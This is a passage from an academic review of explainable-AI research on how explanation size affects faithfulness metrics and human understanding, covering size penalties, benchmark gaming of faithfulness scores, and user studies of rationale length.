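Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, varied the weight on size directly. Their networks produce a prediction and an explanation together. During training, each network runs a second time with the explanation kept and everything else altered. Training minimises

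prediction error + λ × error on the altered input + ξ × explanation size

The penalty weight in this formula is ξ, while λ controls how strongly training requires the explanation to preserve the prediction. Bassan and colleagues fixed λ at 1 in the image experiments and tuned only ξ. On handwritten digits, raising ξ made explanations smaller but less often sufficient to keep the prediction, and lowering it did the opposite. As ξ approached zero, the explanations settled at half the image instead of growing to cover all of it. They think this happened because of how pixels are selected. A pixel belongs to the explanation if its score is at least 0.5, and random starting values put about half the pixels above that threshold. Half an image is probably enough to keep the prediction, so the selection did not have to change during training.

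The next table gives results for the tuned networks. "Prediction kept" is the share of test cases in which the explanation preserved the predicted class. The last column is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

| Data | Change to everything else | Size | Prediction kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | small worst-case changes | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
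| Digits | random values | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| Digits | zeros | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| ImageNet photographs | small worst-case changes | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | mask tokens | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
| Film reviews | random words | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |

On the digits, the explanations with zeros were about 36 times as large as those with random values, so a size of "1 percent" or "24 percent" means little unless we know how the rest of the image was changed. The small worst-case changes alter each pixel only slightly and leave most of the digit visible, so it's unsurprising that a tiny explanation was enough. The result for random values is harder to interpret, since 0.65 percent of a digit image is about five pixels. The network may have learned to encode its answer in which pixels it selects, and this kind of training doesn't rule that out.

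Preferring short explanations can make a model's predictions less accurate, as the large loss on ImageNet shows. On film reviews, the loss was under one point. Bassan and colleagues note that weaker penalties would preserve accuracy but might produce worse explanations.

Explanations can be both short and faithful without retraining the model. SIS, which searches for sufficient subsets of an existing model's input, explained film reviews with 22.57 percent of the text and kept the prediction 97.89 percent of the time when mask tokens replaced the rest. Its explanations were smaller than the retrained network's and almost as reliable, but took about 15 seconds per review instead of a thousandth of a second. In the same test, Anchors used only 1.12 percent of the text but kept the prediction 39.6 percent of the time. On the sentence-pair task, SIS kept the prediction only 49.29 percent of the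 time, against 95.88 percent for the retrained network, whose explanations were three times as large.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck found that accepting a little uncertainty can make explanations much shorter. They measure an explanation by its same-decision probability, which is the probability that the classifier makes the same decision when they keep the elements in the explanation and fill in the others with values that realistically go with them. They look for the explanation of at most k elements with the highest average score over these completions. This average is easier to compute than the same-decision probability and gives a lower bound on it.

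One test of the method used census records with eleven features per person, such as age and education. An explanation that guaranteed the decision needed 4.30 features on average, or 39 percent of them. Two features, or 18 percent, gave an average same-decision probability of 0.95, and a single feature gave 0.88. More than half of the features in the guaranteed explanation were therefore needed to raise the probability from 0.95 to 1. But 0.95 is an average over people, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the decision was less secure for some of them. The features also have no order, and the results could be different for a sequence with strong repetition.

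### Shorter rationales that are also more faithful

A shorter explanation sometimes scores better than a longer one because the longer one includes evidence against the prediction. *Variable Instance-Level Explainability for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) uses this to choose an explanation length for each text. The method ranks the words, masks the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, and keeps the length that changes the model's output most. It has no size penalty, so an explanation is shorter than the limit only if masking more words would change the output less.

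Rationales could cover at most 20 percent of the text in three datasets and 10 percent in abstracts of medical trials. The chosen rationales averaged about 16 percent for film-review sentences and news items, 8 to 14 percent for reading-comprehension passages and 6 to 7 percent for medical abstracts. Faithfulness was measured by masking each rationale and testing how well the model still classified the text, with a lower F1 score counted as more faithful. The average F1 score was 61.6 for the best single ranking method with rationales at the full limit, and 54.4 when both the length and the ranking method were chosen separately for each text.

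Most of that improvement came from choosing the ranking method for each text. Doing this with a fixed length lowered the score to 55.5, so variable length accounted for only 1.1 of the 7.2 points. Still, the rationales became shorter without becoming less faithful by this measure.

The final version of *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) also reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency for 48 combinations of dataset, ranking method and rationale type. Switching from fixed to variable lengths, which made the rationales shorter, improved comprehensiveness in 25 combinations, left it about the same in 13 and worsened it in 10. The improvement is partly built in, because the method picks the length that causes the largest change when the words are masked, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency worsened in 42 combinations,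 usually by a small amount.

A short rationale can still be preferable, as an example from one medical abstract shows. The model wrongly predicted that a measurement at twelve months had "increased significantly". The fixed-length rationale included the sentence reporting no difference at twelve months, along with an earlier passage about significantly better results at three and six months. The shorter rationale contained only the earlier passage, which makes the model's mistake much easier to see. Both rationales got perfect scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so neither test distinguished them.

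### How the tests depend on size

Comprehensiveness generally rises with length, as the curves for the four text datasets showed. Sufficiency can also reward length, because keeping the whole input leaves the score unchanged and so gives a sufficiency of zero. Bassan and colleagues similarly point out that the full input always preserves the prediction. Comparing a 10 percent rationale with a 30 percent one may therefore measure the difference in their sizes rather than in their faithfulness.

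Dividing by the drop from blanking the whole input doesn't solve this. If F is that full drop, the normalised scores that Chrysostomou and Aletras use reduce to

- normalised comprehensiveness = D / F
- normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / F

provided that none of the drops is negative. Higher is better for both. In the twelve-step recording, F is 0.86, so window B scores 0.63 on both measures, window C scores 0.94 and the whole recording scores a perfect 1. Normalising makes scores from different models and recordings easier to compare, since a model that gives a blank input 0.40 has less room to fall than one that gives it 0.04. It doesn't change the ranking of windows within one recording. It also becomes unstable when F is close to zero, because tiny differences in the drop turn into large differences in the score.

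Another approach is to average over several sizes, as the ERASER benchmark does with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. Every method is then tested at the same sizes, and no single arbitrary length determines the result. For a passage of 305 words, these sizes are about 3, 15, 31, 61 and 153 words. For a sentence of 18 words, the two smallest sizes are less than one word, so they add nothing new or depend on rounding. The average also measures how well a method ranks words rather than how good a particular explanation is, so researchers can use it to compare methods but not to decide whether a reader should see ten words or thirty.

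Comparing explanations of equal size avoids the direct advantage of length, but the chosen size can still favour one of them. Chrysostomou and Aletras give the example "It's just incredibly dull". A limit of 20 percent left room only for "incredibly", while at 40 percent their method selected "incredibly dull". A test at the smaller size would therefore compare explanations that each contain only part of the evidence.

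The tests can disagree even when the candidates are the same size. In the phrase "not bad, great", both candidates were single words, but comprehensiveness ranked "not" first and sufficiency ranked "great" first.

Even a large improvement at a fixed size may not come from better explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by adding a second model that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the rationale or has had the rationale removed. Complete texts go to the original classifier. If only the rationale remains, the combined system assigns full confidence to the original prediction, and if the rationale is missing, it assigns none. Its predictions and explanations for complete texts stay the same, but its test scores rise dramatically.

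All the rationales in this experiment covered 10 percent of the text. On film reviews, the changes in comprehensiveness were:

| Source of the rationale | Original classifier | With the added model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the added model, random words scored higher than any of the real methods did without it. The measurements correctly describe how the combined system responds to missing words, but they are weak evidence of how it classifies a complete review. Although few people would build such a system by accident, training on partly masked inputs, which several methods use to make explanations more reliable, also changes how a model responds to missing words. Scores may therefore rise after such training even if the selected words are no better. Hsia and colleagues conclude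 that the measures, in their current form, are unsuitable as targets for explanation research.

Shanklin and colleagues describe eight existing tests of faithfulness in terms of the same three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. These choices include which sizes to test and how much weight to give each, so those should also fit the claim the explanation is meant to support.

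In the twelve-sentence review, sentence 2 is a faithful explanation if the claim is that one sentence was enough for a negative prediction. The explanation must also include sentence 11 to support the claim that the prediction would have changed without the evidence. If a size penalty removes sentence 11, that claim becomes false.

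## Do people understand shorter explanations better?

Leaving sentence 11 out of the explanation might be worthwhile if the shorter version helped the reader. Most size penalties assume that a smaller explanation takes less effort to read and that less effort leads to better understanding. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the effort a reader needs to understand it, but they found that the formulas researchers use for complexity in effect measure size, so a low score usually shows only that the explanation is small.

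Designers of explanation methods often give little support for the assumption. Fouladgar and colleagues cite no study for it where they introduce SSET's bonus. In *InteDisUX*, another method for time series, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that people prefer explanations that are both simple and informative, and cite a 1993 psychology experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall. Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the experiment. Participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight, was tired and felt sick. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the one that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had caught a stomach virus.

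"Simple" here means having fewer causes, not fewer words or fewer seconds of a recording. A forty-second window of steadily rising skin conductance may show a single cause, while two five-second windows elsewhere may show two. The participants may also have chosen pregnancy because one condition seemed likelier than three at once. Miller reports that Lombrozo tested this by telling participants how common each illness was, with figures that made the separate causes more likely than the single one. This weakened the preference for a single cause but didn't remove it, so people do seem to like explanations with fewer causes, although the one they liked here was probably wrong.

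Other experiments in the same review support more complete explanations. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in correctness and completeness. People understood the system most accurately when explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort. Correct but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. A short, faithful window is also correct but incomplete.

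*Explainable AI* (2017), another survey of the psychology, gives more support to short explanations. It reports that people usually explain an event by picking one or two causes, and that listeners can typically fill in the rest. But listeners need background knowledge to do this, which someone looking at five seconds of a sensor recording may not have.

### Guessing a review's verdict from part of its text

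Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*. Their model, LimitedInk, selects words from a text and classifies the text from those words alone. They controlled the length with the sorted-mask penalty from Fong and colleagues and added a penalty on breaks in the selection. They trained five versions, which kept 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the text. On film reviews, the best version kept half the words and had an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that read the full text.

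The human test used 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly. Readers saw only the selected words, with dots of random length in the gaps to hide the review's length. They guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. No reader saw two versions of the same review, since the versions together might have revealed most of the text. The 110 participants completed 1,169 assignments, each with five reviews, one at each explanation length.

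Other readers saw random words from the same reviews, with the same word count and about the same number of separate pieces. At 10 percent, readers guessed the model's label correctly 61 percent of the time from the rationales and 63 percent of the time from the random text. They weren't more confident with the rationales either. The next table gives readers' F1 scores for the negative reviews:

| Share of the review shown | Rationale | Random text | Difference |
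|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The random text serves as a control because people guess better when they see more of a review, however the words were chosen. As the share of the review shown rose from 10 to 50 percent, the score for random text rose by 0.08 and the score for rationales by 0.17. About half of the improvement for rationales might therefore have come from seeing more words rather than from the model's selection.

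It is safer to conclude that the model's choice of words gave readers no detectable help at the 10 percent length than that the shortest rationales were worse than random words. Each condition had roughly 585 judgments at that length, so a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares which labels readers chose, not how often they were right.

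Shen and colleagues suggest that readers have most of the information they need at about 40 percent of the text, whereas most earlier studies of the same reviews used 10 to 30 percent. The rationale score only roughly levels off at that length, since for positive reviews it still rose from 0.81 at 40 percent to 0.85 at 50 percent.

The study tested only film reviews and only rationales from LimitedInk, as its authors acknowledge. Another limitation is that each length came from a separately trained model, so the 10 percent and 50 percent rationales explain different models. And because the model had classified all the reviews correctly, readers could guess its answer by working out what the reviewer thought, without learning how the model made its decision.

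Shorter explanations might also work if their words were chosen better. For *PALRACE* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, people marked the words in a passage that mattered for answering a question. They knew their bonus would depend on answering such questions at least a week later with only the marked words visible. In that later session, they chose the right answer from four options 73.41 percent of the time. Some saw words they had marked themselves, so memory may have helped. Still, a selection made for human readers can evidently leave out much of a text and remain useful.

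A model's selection may leave out words that a person needs. Shen and colleagues describe a selection that includes "life affirming" but omits the "not" before it. A classifier may still predict the correct label if it has learned how such selections relate to the labels, but a reader will take the words at face value.

### Speed, accuracy, confidence and preference

The clearest benefit of a shorter explanation is that people get through it faster. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave participants sets of rules that supposedly explained why a system had recommended certain meals or medicines to aliens, and asked them to check whether each recommendation followed from the rules. The recommendations were for aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each additional line added 3.8 seconds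 for meals and 3.3 seconds for medicines. Participants also liked longer explanations less. Their accuracy fell only slightly as explanations got longer, and the statistical evidence for a fall was strong only for medicines.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added two tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants had to predict the recommendation from the rules and work out whether a changed observation would alter the result. An extra line added only about one second, and length had no significant effect on accuracy.

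These experiments may underestimate the effect of length on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, so people could make up for a harder explanation by taking more time, which a nurse with ten seconds can't do. Lage and colleagues also mention a house-price experiment in which people predicted a model's output less accurately from longer explanations. Rule lists are also quite different from highlighted windows, since a reader has to search the list for the rule that applies.

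The most relevant time-series experiment varied how correct the highlighting was, not its size. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people artificial recordings with highlighted regions and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated classifier would choose. Participants practised on 20 recordings with feedback, then did 20 without it. The highlighting overlapped the decisive region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Participants predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 percent than at 100, but the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive.

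Even when the highlighting was completely correct, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. So a short, perfectly faithful window can still leave many readers unable to say how the model decides.

Asking people how well they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own understanding, and their answers to similar questions, were associated with accurate predictions only when the highlighting was fully correct. With a real model, readers don't know whether the highlighting is fully correct.

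Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar mismatch in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). People classified texts in two tasks using rationales from several sources, then rated their own confidence and the rationales' readability. When the rationales were scattered words, accuracy, confidence and readability rose together on one task. On the other, people were slightly more confident with the rationales that led to the lowest accuracy (confidence 2.56 out of 4, accuracy 0.58) than with those that led to the highest (confidence 2.45, accuracy 0.66).

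People sometimes find longer explanations more plausible. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed people 158 pairs of rules on four topics and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. Each pair had a short rule and a longer one that applied about as widely. People tended to prefer the longer rule for poisonous and edible mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and preference) and for the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no detectable difference for traffic accidents or films.

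Part of this preference came from misunderstanding the word "and". A rule with more conditions joined by "and" applies to fewer cases, but people may read "and" as adding cases, as in "friends and colleagues". When Fürnkranz and colleagues screened out participants who misread "and", the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28. They also describe a study in which medical experts rejected a computer's rules as too short. *Explainable agency* (2024) describes a hypothesis that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains.

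None of this shows that people understand longer explanations better. Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical decision support in which very detailed explanations made people trust the system more but also rely on it too much. People given short explanations or none didn't over-rely on it but trusted it less. So a designer who chooses the length by asking users what they like may get an explanation that persuades them without helping them notice mistakes.

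The main purpose of cited passages is to help people check for mistakes. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), people judged whether a system's answers to 470 questions were correct, half of which were wrong. Showing an extracted passage as the rationale raised the log-odds of a correct judgment by 0.24, enough to move someone from 50 percent to 56 percent. With notes added to make the passage easier to follow out of context, the gain was 0.16, so there is no sign that the notes improved accuracy. The experiment didn't compare short rationales with long ones.

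In some settings, highlighting words may not be enough, however long or short the highlight is. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) used explanations of a system that detects fake reviews. They found highlighted words insufficient by themselves and wanted to know why the words mattered, which a shorter highlight doesn't explain.

### Counting elements or counting pieces

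All these experiments measure size by counting, but the number of elements may be the wrong thing to count. Suppose one explanation highlights nine consecutive steps of a heart trace and another highlights five single steps far apart. The second is smaller by every measure used so far. Yet a reader can see the first as one bump, while for the second they have to look in five separate places and have some idea of how the steps are related.

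Research on memory gives some support for counting pieces. Narayanan and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An item can itself be a group, so the nine letters "CIAFBINSA" are easier to remember as three items, CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, a complete sentence may be easier to understand than its most important word alone, because the reader doesn't have to guess the rest.

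The rule experiments also suggest that total length isn't all that matters. In some versions, a concept such as "windy" was defined on its own line, and other lines referred to it by name. In others, the full definition appeared inside the longer lines that used it. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster with fewer, longer lines, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected. However, people given the shorter lines also had to look up the named concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of lines.

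A penalty on breaks can favour the run of nine steps over the five scattered steps. With only a size penalty, the run scores 9 and the scattered steps score 5, so the scattered steps have the advantage. The weights that Lei and colleagues used for beer reviews count each separate piece as four extra words, which raises the penalty to 9 + 4 = 13 for the run and 5 + 5 × 4 = 25 for the scattered steps. In this example, the run has the lower penalty whenever an extra piece adds more penalty than an extra step.

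Evidence that such penalties help readers is much weaker than the argument for them. Shen and colleagues included a break penalty to make rationales easier to interpret. When they removed it, LimitedInk's F1 on film reviews fell from 0.90 to 0.81, but F1 measures how well the model classified the reviews, not how well people understood them. Their human test can't separate the two effects either, because the random text had about as many pieces as the rationales. *InteDisUX* merges neighbouring stretches of a recording partly so that users have less to look at. Tran and colleagues report that it was more faithful than three rival methods on all 12 datasets and more robust on 8, but neither measure shows whether the merged stretches are easier to read.

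A direct test would show readers the same number of words in one, three or nine pieces, drawn from equally informative parts of the text, and measure their speed and accuracy. The results might differ between text and sensor data. In text, the words between two important phrases often hold a sentence together, so including them helps the reader even if the model ignored them. In the twelve-step recording, window C is a single piece and easy to see, but a reader may reasonably assume the model relied on all of it, including the three weak steps in the middle.
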